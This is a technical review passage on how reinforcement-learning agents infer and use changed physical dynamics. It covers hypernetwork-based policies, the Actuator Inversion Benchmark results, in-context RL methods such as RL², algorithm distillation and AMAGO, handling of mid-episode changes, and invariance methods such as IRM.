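To find out what z represents, Röder and colleagues took an observation from a test episode, inferred z, shifted one of its eight numbers by one standard deviation, and used the frozen world model to predict the next 50 steps with and without the shift. They repeated this 2,500 times for each number and trained a classifier to tell the shifted trajectories from the originals. They then looked more closely at the number whose shift was easiest to detect.

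For Ball-in-Cup this was the sixth number. With the cup's motors off, so that the ball only swung, shifting this number produced an imagined ball that hung higher, swung less widely and moved faster, as a ball does on a shorter string under stronger gravity. On Walker, shifting the third number let an imagined figure that had fallen get up and walk on, as it might with stronger motors.

These changes are in a plausible direction, so z affects the model's physics and isn't just a label for training episodes. The evidence is weaker on which physical quantity changed, because the classifier shows only that a shift has a visible effect, and the physical interpretation rests on inspecting selected trajectories. A stricter test would set the simulator to the supposed new gravity and check whether the imagined and simulated swings agree.

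The sixth number also combines gravity and string length, which are separate settings in the simulator. For small swings, a pendulum's period depends only on the ratio of length to gravity, so timing alone can't distinguish a shorter string from stronger gravity. An encoder trained on prediction need not separate two causes if predicting the agent's experience rarely requires it. This is harmless when the same action works for both, but the policy could choose the wrong action in a test where they require different ones.

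## How should the policy use what has been inferred?

The simplest way to use an agent's estimate z of its context is concatenation, which appends z to the state and feeds the longer vector to the policy network. Gravity, for example, becomes one more input alongside the joint angles. Beukman and colleagues call this the predominant approach, and DALI, the method of Röder and colleagues, also passes z on as an extra input. Beukman and colleagues object that concatenation ignores the difference between a changing state and a lasting context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects more broadly that researchers treat context as "a monolithic, static observable". Some parts of context stay fixed or drift slowly while others change within an episode, and Biedenkapp argues that these may need different learning mechanisms.

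Gating multiplies features computed from the state by numbers computed from the context. A gate can amplify a feature, set it to zero or flip its sign. *Gated networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015) defines a gated network as one that multiplies the outputs of at least two neurons. Researchers first used such networks to learn relationships between two inputs, such as the pixels of two images.

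A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given z, it generates some of the policy's weights, so the policy computes a different function of the state in each context. A generated weight matrix can rescale features, as a gate does, and can also mix or swap them. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* treats gates and hypernetworks as one family because both multiply one input by another, and shows that such layers strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent.

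### Multiplying the state by the context

For the motor with an unknown sign, the best action for the next landing was −c·s, or −E[c]·s for an agent unsure of the sign. Both rules multiply the state by the context. A single gate can do this multiplication, and so can a hypernetwork that outputs −c as the policy's weight on s.

A network that receives s and c side by side has more trouble representing the rule −c·s. Most such networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), so the function they compute is piecewise linear. They divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Raising c by 0.1 within a region therefore changes the output by the same amount whatever the value of s, whereas in the rule the change is proportional to s. Benad and colleagues use this to prove that no finite ReLU network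 with s and z as inputs can represent their product exactly over a continuous range of both, but a hypernetwork with an equally simple policy can.

The proof depends on that continuous range. If c is always exactly +1 or −1, and s stays between −1 and 1, then

−c·s = |s − c| − 1,

and two ReLUs are enough to compute the right-hand side. The difficulty comes when the input is an uncertain estimate. In the noisy-motor example, a belief of 0.77 gave E[c] = 0.54. If the point is already at zero, the right action is 0, but the formula gives 0.54 − 1 = −0.46. Training on intermediate estimates would correct this at the price of more regions.

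Concatenation can therefore work, but the network needs many small regions to approximate one multiplication. Benad and colleagues expect this approximation to be fragile, because a small error in z near the boundary between two regions can change the action a lot. Their theorem does not cover transformers, whose attention layers already multiply inputs together.

### The Decision Adapter

Beukman and colleagues tested the hypernetwork approach in 2023 with a design called the Decision Adapter. An adapter is a small network A inserted between two layers of a larger one. If the earlier layer outputs x, the next layer receives x + A(x). In the Decision Adapter, a hypernetwork generates the weights of A from the true context. The rest of the training procedure stays the same. Because the same hypernetwork is used for all contexts, it can also generate weights for a context the agent has never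 encountered.

One of their tests resembles the motor example. A number x changes at the rate c·a, and the agent has to hold it near zero. The researchers trained agents with c equal to −5, −1, 1 and 5, and tested them at 201 values of c between −10 and 10. All agents used the same learning algorithm, with roughly equal numbers of weights and 16 random seeds per method. The agent without access to c generalised badly. Concatenation and gating did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, including on values outside the training range.

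The three designs performed about equally on cartpole with poles of different lengths, where one policy can do well at every length. Their performance differed only when the researchers added irrelevant variables to the context and changed the value of these variables from 1 in training to 0 in the tests. The Decision Adapter did much better with 100 such variables than concatenation did with 20. Results were similar on a four-legged robot of varying mass. This matters because a designer often doesn't know which physical quantities affect the dynamics and may include too many.

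All of this assumed that the agent knows the true context. When Beukman and colleagues added noise to the context, the adapter got worse as the noise grew and did only about as well as concatenation. An inferred context always contains some noise, so a hypernetwork that relies on inference needs a steady z.

### DMA*-SH: one set of generated weights for three networks

Benad and colleagues combine inference with a hypernetwork in a method called DMA*-SH, for "dynamics model-aligned, shared hypernetwork". It builds on their prediction-trained encoder. The encoder's window holds 24 transitions in the simplest tasks and 128 in the others, and the encoder receives a random fifth of them in random order. During training, each sampled state, action and change in state has a 40 per cent chance of being replaced with a vector of zeros.

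A linear layer then combines the three parts of each transition, and a normalisation step divides the result by its average absolute value, so its overall size carries no information. A recurrent network processes the sequence and produces eight numbers in two groups of four. A softmax then makes the numbers in each group positive and sum to 1, which gives z. Because z is bounded, a robot far heavier than any in training can't push it to values far larger than those the other networks were trained on.

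The hypernetwork turns z into the weights ω of an adapter, which compresses 256 features to 32, expands them back to 256 and adds the result to the original features. The dynamics model, the policy and the critic each contain an adapter with these same weights, along with ordinary weights of their own.

Training alternates between two kinds of update. One reduces the dynamics model's squared prediction error by adjusting the encoder, the hypernetwork and the dynamics model's own weights. The other uses the reward-based losses to adjust the policy's and the critic's own weights while holding ω constant, so the policy has to learn to work with adapters trained only for prediction. At test time only z and ω change, as new transitions enter the window.

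The motor example suggests why weights that help to predict the next state could also help to choose an action. Prediction requires the product c·a and control requires −c·s, so an adapter that multiplies its features by c is useful for both. The policy's own layers can learn to pass the position through the adapter, and the dynamics model's layers can learn to pass the action through it.

Ablations support the separation. When Benad and colleagues let the policy's loss change the hypernetwork, returns fell almost to zero on the non-overlapping tasks they tried. Giving each of the three networks its own hypernetwork also lowered the scores. They attribute this to the quality of the learning signal. An agent that mistakes the motor's sign early in training fails whatever else it does, so the reward gives it little guidance, whereas prediction errors are informative from the first transition.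 However, the design trains 79 per cent slower than a plain version that appends z to the state.

### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

The benchmark's main comparison covers 14 simulated tasks, nine of which have contexts that do not overlap. Some of these nine reverse the motors, and others swap two control channels, so that the command for an arm's shoulder drives its wrist. One has continuous coefficients whose signs determine which way the agent should push. The five overlapping tasks vary only quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength.

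For each task, Benad and colleagues drew 20 contexts for training, 20 for interpolation and 20 for extrapolation. They trained every method with 10 random seeds and ran 10 episodes in each context. They scaled the returns between fixed bounds for each task and took interquartile means. One baseline, AMAGO, is a general-purpose agent that relies on its memory of the episode and has many more weights than the others.

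| Agent | All three sets, all tasks | Extrapolation, all tasks | Extrapolation, overlapping | Extrapolation, non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| AMAGO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| True context, appended | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| True context, Decision Adapter | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Inferred z, appended, plain encoder (DMA) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
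| Inferred z, appended, masking and normalisation (DMA*) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Inferred z, shared hypernetwork (DMA*-SH) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Across all three sets, DMA*-SH scored 0.79 without access to the context, while the Decision Adapter scored 0.76 with the true context. DMA*-SH's lead over domain randomisation was much larger on the non-overlapping tasks (0.80 to 0.41) than on the overlapping ones (0.76 to 0.71).

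The extrapolation scores also show how much each part of the method contributes. With non-overlapping contexts, replacing concatenation with a hypernetwork raised the score by 0.05, both for agents that knew the context (0.64 to 0.69) and for agents that inferred it (0.68 to 0.73). With overlapping contexts, the gains were 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. This fits the argument about multiplication, although the effect is modest. Masking and normalisation contributed slightly more, raising the non-overlapping score from 0.61 to 0.68. Benad and colleagues compared masking ratios and normalisation schemes on six of the benchmark's tasks, including their extrapolation contexts, so the two improved versions may score slightly higher here than they would on new tasks.

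In extrapolation, DMA*-SH beat domain randomisation by 58.1 per cent and the agent with the true context appended by 11.5 per cent. The first version of the paper, *Dynamics-aligned shared hypernetworks for zero-shot actuator inversion* (2026), reported gains of 111.8 and 16.1 per cent on held-out tasks with reversed motors. Domain randomisation scores so low on such tasks that the gain over it depends heavily on how many of them the average includes.

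All three test sets use the motor modes seen in training, with motors either normal or reversed and channels either straight or swapped. Only the continuous parameters take new values. In the point-mass task with swapped channels, for example, the mass lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and between 0.1 and 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2.0 in extrapolation. The agent therefore has to recognise one of two familiar modes in a body of unfamiliar mass. The benchmark reverses all of a robot's motors together, so an arm with a single reversed joint would be a new mode, and these scores don't measure how the agent would cope with it.

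This may also explain why DMA*-SH's score fell less in extrapolation on the non-overlapping tasks (from 0.84 in training to 0.73) than on the overlapping ones (from 0.84 to 0.59). In most of the non-overlapping tasks, half of the context is always familiar. In the overlapping tasks, both parameters leave the training range at once, and some combinations, such as weak motors under strong gravity, may limit the reward any policy can get.

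### Should z vary smoothly?

PEARL and VariBAD both train z with a penalty that keeps it close to a normal distribution. Benad and colleagues argue that this suits reversed motors poorly, because a normal distribution favours values between the two modes, where no sensible action exists. VariBAD struggled on two non-overlapping tasks but did about as well as other methods on an overlapping one. However, a version of PEARL in the benchmark whose encoder learns from prediction scored 0.65 in non-overlapping extrapolation, below DMA*-SH but above the plain encoder, which has no such penalty and scored 0.61. The penalty therefore can't be as harmful as their argument implies. On overlapping tasks, this version of PEARL had the highest extrapolation score, 0.60.

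*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* shows theoretically that an agent's regret under new dynamics depends on how much a small change in the trajectory can change the encoder's output. Its method trains the encoder to keep that change small. In simulated robots under severe shifts, including structural failures that nobody had modelled, the resulting agent did better than agents that identify explicit physical parameters. A policy that uses a smooth encoder can still switch behaviour sharply. For example, normal and reversed motors produce very different trajectories, so the encoder can place them far apart and the policy can respond to them in opposite ways.

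### Less information, better returns

Benad and colleagues estimated the mutual information between z and the true context for the plain encoder, the improved encoder and DMA*-SH. DMA*-SH had the highest returns even though its z contained the least information about the context, whereas one would expect more information to help.

Their explanation is that some parts of the context matter much more than others. If a policy has to push a point mass to a target, mistaking the motor's sign sends the mass the wrong way, but the exact mass makes little difference to the best push. Information about the mass then mostly adds variation to the policy's input. Suppose z is a single number centred on +1 for normal motors and −1 for reversed ones, plus a part that depends on the mass and has a variance of 0.25. If both modes are equally common, the total variance is 1.25. Removing the part that depends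 on mass discards information and lowers the variance to 1, but leaves the two modes just as far apart.

Benad and colleagues connect this to learning through the policy gradient, the noisy estimate of how to change the policy's weights. They prove that

variance of the gradient ≤ V₀ + L²·(total variance of z),

where V₀ covers the noise that remains when z is fixed, and L limits how quickly the average gradient can change with z. Dropping the information about mass lowers the right-hand side, which may make learning steadier.

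The inequality gives only an upper bound on the variance, so lowering the bound need not lower the variance itself. The bound also counts the useful distance between the two modes as variance, and it would be lowest for a constant z, which is useless. The inequality shows that less information can accompany steadier learning, but whether that happened here has to be checked against the experiments.

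In the point-mass task with reversible motors, the average z for different masses under the same sign pointed in almost the same direction in DMA*-SH, with cosine similarities near 1. In the version that appends z, the similarities ranged from 0.53 to 1. Opposite signs remained distinct in DMA*-SH, with similarities of roughly 0.14 to 0.23. Returns rose sharply and levelled off at the same time as the information about the sign. The encoder kept gaining information about the mass, but returns did not improve further.

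The results differed for a two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. The arm's length affects where each movement takes the hand, and z's information about length kept rising along with the returns long after z had identified the motor's sign. The encoder therefore doesn't discard all continuous parameters. The training loss has no term that rewards compression, and Benad and colleagues call their explanation post hoc. They suggest that a small z and heavy masking leave room mainly for whatever most improves prediction, which in these tasks is usually the motor's mode.

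The same account may explain why agents with the true context scored lower. They receive the exact mass whether or not it matters, and can overfit to the 20 values in the training set. Röder and colleagues suspected similar overfitting when agents that knew the exact gravity did worse than DALI. If this explanation is right, giving the Decision Adapter the motor's mode but not the mass should improve its extrapolation on tasks where mass hardly affects the best action.

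## Can a general memory do the inference by itself?

The methods described so far have a separate component for the context, usually an encoder that outputs z. A simpler proposal is to train one network with a memory to maximize reward across many tasks, and let training determine what the network stores. In a new task, the contents of the memory change while the weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. "Context" in that name means the record of interaction available to the network, not the hidden parameters of the physics, so "history" is a less confusing word.

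### A memory of one number

The noisy motor shows how fixed weights can produce changing behaviour. A push a followed by a movement d added 2·a·d/σ² to the log odds of a positive sign, so the agent needs to carry only one number, h, which starts at zero. After each move it applies

h ← h + a·d,

and if only the next landing counts, its best action is

a = −s·tanh(h/σ²).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and tanh(h/σ²) is exactly E[c]. For the push and movement in the earlier example, h is 0.15, and the two formulas give the same action as Bayes' rule did. Only h changes during the episode. A recurrent network with suitable weights can compute both formulas, and its behavior would look as if it were learning the sign.

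Whether reward alone leads training to such weights depends on how many landings the reward covers. An agent trained only on the next landing gains nothing by probing, but one trained on the total reward from two landings can gain by making a probing push and using the result.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general method in *RL²*. They draw a decision problem at random, let a recurrent network act in it for several episodes, and then draw another. At each step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes of the same problem and is reset for each new problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward over all the episodes of a problem, so exploring in the first episode can be worthwhile if it leads to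 more reward in later ones.

In one test, Duan and colleagues gave RL² problems with ten states and five actions, drawing each problem's transition probabilities and average rewards at random. With ten episodes of ten steps, RL² earned 156 points, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed method and 100 for random actions. With 100 episodes, it earned 1,914 points, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method. Ten episodes allow an average of only two tries for each pair of state and action, and Duan and colleagues think RL² did well there because it sooner started to exploit what it had learned. Rewards and transitions changed together, so the scores don't measure how well the network inferred the dynamics alone.

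Another test points to a weakness in the training. The agent chose among 50 slot-machine levers for 500 pulls. RL² earned 439 points, while an approximation to the Bayes-optimal rule earned 464. The same kind of network matched the rule's score when it was trained to imitate that rule. The memory could therefore hold the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

### Copying a learner

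Algorithm distillation relies on imitation throughout. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first train a separate ordinary agent on each of many tasks and save everything it does, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then train a transformer to predict each action from the current observation and the preceding history, by minimising

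−Σ log P(action | history, observation).

The history must span several episodes to show the agent improving. To predict the improving agent's next action, the transformer must infer both how good the agent is now and how it will improve next. At test time, the transformer starts a new task with an empty history and fills the history with its own experience as it acts. Its input includes rewards, but the training objective doesn't maximise them.

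Laskin and colleagues tested this on slot machines with ten levers. In training, the reward was more likely under odd-numbered levers 95 per cent of the time, and in the test it was more likely under even-numbered levers just as often. Algorithm distillation and RL² both adapted to problems like those in training, but algorithm distillation coped better with the reversal. A transformer trained only on expert actions did poorly in both cases, since expert data contain no examples of learning from a mistake. Their other tasks hid a goal, or a key and a door, in a room or a maze. All these tests changed only where the reward was and left the effects of the actions the same.

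A model trained to imitate a learning algorithm can be expected to behave like one, but it is less obvious why training on return should have the same effect. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) prove a limited result for a simplified transformer that reads data from a task and predicts the value of a state under a fixed policy. With certain weights, each layer performs one step of temporal difference learning, a standard method that moves a state's estimated value towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. They show that these weights are among the global minimisers of the training loss, and that the prediction error approaches zero as layers are added. The proof covers value prediction but not the choice of actions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach these weights.

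### How AMAGO trains a long memory

AMAGO (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023), the general-purpose agent in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, trains on return, like RL², but replaces the recurrent network with a transformer whose context can span one or more whole episodes. It learns off-policy, storing past trajectories and training on them repeatedly.

At each step, a small network turns the observation, last action and reward into a vector. The transformer reads the sequence of vectors and outputs a summary. One small network (the actor) uses this summary to choose an action, and another (the critic) uses it to estimate the return. Earlier off-policy agents usually had separate sequence models for the actor and the critic, because sharing one made training unstable. Grigsby and colleagues made sharing work by preventing the actor's loss from altering the critic and by keeping the two losses on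 a predictable scale. They also changed the attention layers, because an agent that learns to recall one exact moment from a long history concentrates its attention on that moment, which can destabilise training.

A long memory is of little use if training ignores distant rewards. Most earlier methods multiplied the value of a reward by 0.99 or less for each step of delay. At that rate, a reward that comes 500 steps after a probing push counts for less than 1 per cent of its size, so the agent has almost no reason to probe for it. AMAGO normally acts with a factor of at least 0.999, so the same reward counts for at least 61 per cent. It trains with many factors at once to keep learning stable.

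For tasks with explicit goals, AMAGO also relabels failures. If the agent was told to reach one place but reached another, AMAGO trains it on a copy of the trajectory with the second place as the goal. This helps when rewards are rare, but it doesn't help the agent identify the physics.

### Should one memory hold everything?

The objection to a single memory is that it mixes three kinds of information: the context, which lasts for the whole episode, the state, which changes at every step, and noise, which the memory should not keep. An agent that learns only from its return gets no direct signal to tell them apart. Röder and colleagues raised this problem with Dreamer's fixed-size memory. Benad and colleagues found that returns nearly collapsed on some tasks when the policy's loss could alter their hypernetwork, although that result concerns one particular design.

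Noise in the return can also hurt performance. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that after one unlucky episode, an agent trained by algorithm distillation often continued to do badly and recovered slowly. They argue that this happens because an episode's return reflects luck as well as good choices, and the luck doesn't average out over a few episodes. In their version, the transformer also predicts its expected return and adds the prediction to the history at every step.

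This raised the average return on all six types of grid puzzle tested. On five of the six, it also reduced the share of episodes that scored at least 5 per cent lower than the previous episode. That share fell from 4.9 to 0.2 per cent on one puzzle, but only from 15.8 to 13.2 per cent on a harder one. Training the same prediction without writing it into the history worked less well, so the contents of the memory mattered.

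Grigsby and colleagues designed AMAGO's summary to estimate the state and the environment together. They argue that in-context reinforcement learning makes so few assumptions that rival methods mostly exploit problems that don't need its flexibility, such as those where the agent sees the full state or someone can label each environment with its parameters. A robot that sees only camera images needs a memory to estimate its own speed, and the same memory can estimate the friction. Supporters can add that training on varied tasks would penalise a memory that confused the state with the environment, so a large enough network with enough tasks would learn whatever separation it needs.

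Measurements by Smirnov and colleagues suggest that state and context overlap. In one of their simulations, a hidden attractor in one of four corners pulls on a point mass. The agent sees the mass's position and velocity but not which corner is pulling. The predictive headroom, or the benefit of knowing the corner, was only 0.112. Resetting the position at random every ten steps raised it to 0.143, and also setting the velocity to zero at each reset raised it to 0.473. The velocity had therefore carried evidence about the corner, even though it is normally considered part of the state. The resets also changed which states the mass visited, so the increase doesn't measure this evidence exactly.

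The case for scale is harder to assess because few experiments isolate the effect of scale. In the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, AMAGO roughly matched an agent that received the true context as an extra input, but it scored below the best method with a separate encoder. A general memory can evidently infer a good deal about changed dynamics. However, the benchmark had only 20 training contexts per task, so the results don't show whether training on thousands would close the gap.

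### Few tests change only the dynamics

That benchmark is unusual because the reward stays the same while the transitions change. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning mostly tested changes in the reward function or simple changes in the transitions. Their grid puzzles differ from one another in rewards and observations. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar conditions by moving goals and obstacles. The safety problem it addresses also matters for changed dynamics, because an agent that learns during deployment has to be safe while it is still learning. Its training method penalises any episode whose expected cost, such as the cost of collisions, exceeds a budget, including the early episodes in which the agent knows least.

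*JEPA-TTT* (2026) cleanly specifies a test of changed dynamics. Only P(s'|s,a) changes, while the states, actions, observations, scoring, starting positions and episode length stay the same. The change happens once and lasts for the whole test. The method keeps training its world model during the test, without access to the score, so it adapts through its weights and not through memory alone. Comparing it with a frozen agent on the same tasks would show what the weight updates add.

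Another 2026 method, *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, changes the physical parameters over time during training. This is meant to encourage exploration and regularise the policy so that it doesn't fit one setting too closely. The evaluation holds the parameters constant, so it doesn't measure how well an agent copes with a change during the test.

### When the motor's sign flips halfway through

A long memory hurts the agent when the dynamics change mid-episode. Suppose the noisy motor can push by only 0.5 in either direction, and the agent pushes at every step. Each push adds 2 on average to the log odds of the true sign. After 20 pushes with a positive sign, the log odds are about 40, which is near certainty. If the sign now flips, each further push subtracts 2 on average, so the agent needs another 20 pushes before it considers the two signs equally likely, and it steers the wrong way until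 then. If the sign flipped after 200 pushes instead, the agent would steer the wrong way for another 200.

The update rule is correct for a sign that never changes, but it fails here because it gives the first push as much weight as the last. PEARL's encoder has the same property because it ignores the order of the transitions it combines.

A short window is the simplest remedy. If the agent counts only its last 16 pushes, the evidence for the old and new signs balances after eight pushes under the new sign. With a window of four, it balances after two, but noise makes the evidence favour the wrong sign about 2 per cent of the time even when the sign is constant. With a window of one, that rises to 16 per cent. The best length depends on how often the dynamics change and how noisy they are.

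Gradual forgetting multiplies the old log odds by a factor below one before adding each new piece of evidence. With a factor of 0.8, the log odds settle near 10 instead of growing without limit, and they cross zero on the fourth piece of evidence after a flip.

Bayes' rule can also allow for change directly. Suppose the agent assumes a 1 per cent chance of a flip at every step. Before each push, its belief in either sign can never exceed 99 per cent, which caps the log odds at about 4.6. Because the agent's confidence is limited in this way, three pushes after a flip are typically enough to reverse its belief. However, someone has to choose the assumed rate or learn it.

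Change detection instead monitors prediction errors and clears the memory when they become too large. An agent that is sure the sign is positive expects a push of 0.5 to move the point by 0.5. After a flip, the point moves by −0.5 on average, an error of two standard deviations. One such error is weak evidence of a flip, since noise alone produces an error at least that large in that direction about 2 per cent of the time, but several in a row are hard to explain by noise. Lowering the error threshold makes the agent react sooner to a flip but also makes it erase a good memory more often.

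Clearing the memory is also wasteful if the old dynamics return. A robot that alternates between carpet and tiles would do better to keep what it learned about each and recognise which one it is on. This requires a long memory and a way to decide which part applies.

A transformer could learn any of these strategies, because its attention can exclude everything before the switch. But training doesn't reward learning them if the dynamics never change within an episode. An agent with a short window may cope without training on such changes, as the three-step estimator of Yu and colleagues did when friction changed partway along the track.

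### What the 2026 survey found

Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem for agents whose weights stay fixed in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They mainly argue that remembering more isn't always better, because old experience can become invalid and may later become valid again. They criticise training only on stable tasks, because this teaches a network to always trust old evidence. A useful training history would sometimes contain experience from before and after a change, with rewards that depend on telling the two apart.

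They also distinguish changes within an episode from domain randomisation. If the physics change only between episodes and the memory is cleared each time, the agent never has to reject outdated evidence. An agent could do well on every new robot body in such a test and still fail when a motor wears out halfway through a run. The context is constant within each episode in DALI and the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent handles sudden changes.

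Researchers have done some of the groundwork. Run and Ding cite a 2025 study of continual in-context learning that measures recovery after a change, theoretical work on how much reward a transformer loses while conditions vary, and NS-Gym, a 2025 suite of environments whose rules change over time. Researchers have also built agents that retrieve selected past experience and agents that accept different sets of actions.

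The gaps the survey identifies are closer to the motor example. It describes changes in what an action does, while the memory still holds examples of the old effect, as under-tested. It also says that researchers rarely compare efficient memory architectures under the same sudden, gradual and recurring changes. Most retrieval systems don't estimate whether a stored experience is still valid, so after a motor flips, a system that retrieves whatever looks similar or earned a high return could select the examples that are now most misleading. There is not yet a theoretical bound on the harm that outdated evidence can do in a finite memory.

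Run and Ding propose a test that would fill part of this gap. The evaluator puts a frozen agent in the same situation after a change and varies only its history. One history contains only recent, valid experience, and another adds successful trajectories from before the change. The difference in return measures how far the old experience misleads the agent. A second test switches from one set of dynamics to another and back again, which detects agents that forget too much. Average return can hide both faults, because very good performance between changes can offset failures after each one.

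### Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game

General-purpose AI models face a broader version of the problem in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026 to introduce the games, reports that humans could solve every environment and that the leading models at the time scored under 1 per cent. Scores on these games don't measure the effect of a dynamics shift. That would require known training dynamics, a test that changes only those dynamics by a known amount, and a comparison of the same agent's returns before and after the change. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to work out the goal as well as the effects of its actions, and nobody can say how much a game's rules differ from what the model met in training.

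## How do invariance methods pick features that hold across environments?

Invariance methods use only features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, so they don't need to infer which environment the agent is in. Researchers developed these methods to predict a target Y from features X. For an agent, Y might be the next state or the reward.

Invariance methods work only if something stays the same across environments. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that no method can generalise beyond its training distribution without assumptions about the task, because the test data could be unrelated to the training data. The assumption behind invariance methods comes from the study of cause and effect.

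### Why causes make stable predictors

A warehouse might record how hard workers push crates, how far each crate slides and how long a scratch it leaves on the floor. The push causes the slide, and the slide causes the scratch. A model could estimate the distance from either the push or the scratch. If the warehouse switches to softer crates, the scratches get shorter and the old rule for converting scratch length into distance stops working. If the workers start pushing harder, the crates slide further, but a given push still moves a crate the same distance.

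*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general principle that a target's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with the target. This may not hold if the model leaves out a direct cause or uses an indirect one instead. For example, a worker's strength affects the distance only through the push, so it stops predicting the distance once a machine does the pushing.

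The principle requires the target's own mechanism to stay the same across environments, and changed dynamics can violate this condition. Waxing the floor makes crates slide further for the same push, which changes the target's mechanism, so the principle applies only if the model also receives the state of the floor. The motor with an unknown sign has the same problem. In s' = s + c·a, the sign c is a direct cause of the next position s'. The relation between a and s' reverses when c changes between environments, so an invariant predictor that does not receive c would have to ignore the agent's action.

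### Regression in two warehouses

A linear example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows how ordinary training goes wrong. Let X1 be the push, Y the distance and X2 the scratch, each measured as a difference from its average:

X1 = noise with variance v
Y = X1 + noise with variance v
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of v differs between warehouses. Fitting a separate least-squares regression in a warehouse with v = 1 and in one with v = 4 gives these weights:

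| Features used | Weights at v = 1 | Weights at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | 1 | 1 |
| Scratch alone | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Push and scratch | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

A regression on both features gives the push a weight of 1/(1+v) and the scratch a weight of v/(1+v). When v is large, the push is a poor guide to the distance but the scratch is just as precise, so the scratch gets more weight. Only a regression on the push alone keeps the same weight as v changes.

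Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fits one model to the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two warehouses, it gives the push a weight of 0.29 and the scratch a weight of 0.71. Its mean squared error is 0.59 in the first warehouse and 0.84 in the second, compared with 1 and 4 for the push alone, so the usual standard of low average error favours keeping the scratch. But in a third warehouse, where v is 1 and the scratches have a noise variance of 100, the pooled model's error is 51, while the error from the push alone is still 1.

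### Testing every set of features

Peters and colleagues turned the principle into a search procedure called invariant causal prediction. It tests every possible set of features to see whether the target's relation to that set is the same in all environments. In the simpler of their two tests, they fit one regression to all the data and check whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The procedure reports only the features that appear in every set that passes.

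The crates show why the last step is needed. Suppose only the pushes differ between two warehouses, with variance 1 in one and 4 in the other, while the noise in the distance and in the scratch has variance 1 in both. The empty set fails because the variance of the distance rises from 2 to 5. The scratch alone fails because its weight moves from 0.67 to 0.83. The push alone passes, but so do the push and scratch together, with weights of 0.5 each and the same error in both warehouses, because nothing has yet disturbed the scratches. The last step selects the push, the only feature in both surviving sets.

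This caution gives the method its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then

P(every reported feature is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α.

The set of true causes passes the invariance test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the features common to all passing sets must lie within it, so the method selects only true causes with at least that probability. It may still miss some or all of them. With data from a single environment, the empty set passes, so the method selects no features.

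Invariance methods can find all of a target's causes only if the environments differ enough. In linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that it is enough to intervene separately on every variable except the target. Two environments can also be enough, for example if the second changes the noise in all the non-target variables at once.

The main practical obstacle is the number of feature sets to test, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10^15 for 50. If at most s of the p features are causes, the number of tests grows only like p^s, and a preliminary regression can remove irrelevant features first. Neither shortcut helps with camera images, because the causes are objects in the scene and no subset of pixels corresponds to them.

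The test also requires the noise to have the same distribution in every environment. In the original two warehouses, where v affects both the push and the distance, the errors in predictions from the push have variance 1 in one warehouse and 4 in the other. The test therefore rejects the correct set, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

### Learning a representation instead

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid these problems. Instead of choosing among given features, it learns a representation Φ(X), which could be the output of a neural network that reads images. A second function w, called the classifier even when the output is a number, turns the representation into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

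minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over w and Φ,
subject to w being a minimiser of R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e.

If an engineer kept Φ and refitted the classifier in any one environment, the result would be no better than the shared w. For squared error, this holds exactly when the average outcome for a given value of Φ is the same in every environment where that value occurs. The noise around that average can vary between environments, so the push passes this test even in the original two warehouses.

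IRM is less conservative than invariant causal prediction because it picks the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. In the example where only the pushes varied, IRM would use both push and scratch and fail as soon as the scratches changed. To avoid this, it needs training environments in which the scratches also varied.

The constraint is hard to optimise, since checking any Φ means solving a separate fitting problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

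minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If the slope in some environment isn't zero, multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 reduces the loss there. For squared error, the slope is 2·E[Φ·(Φ − Y)].

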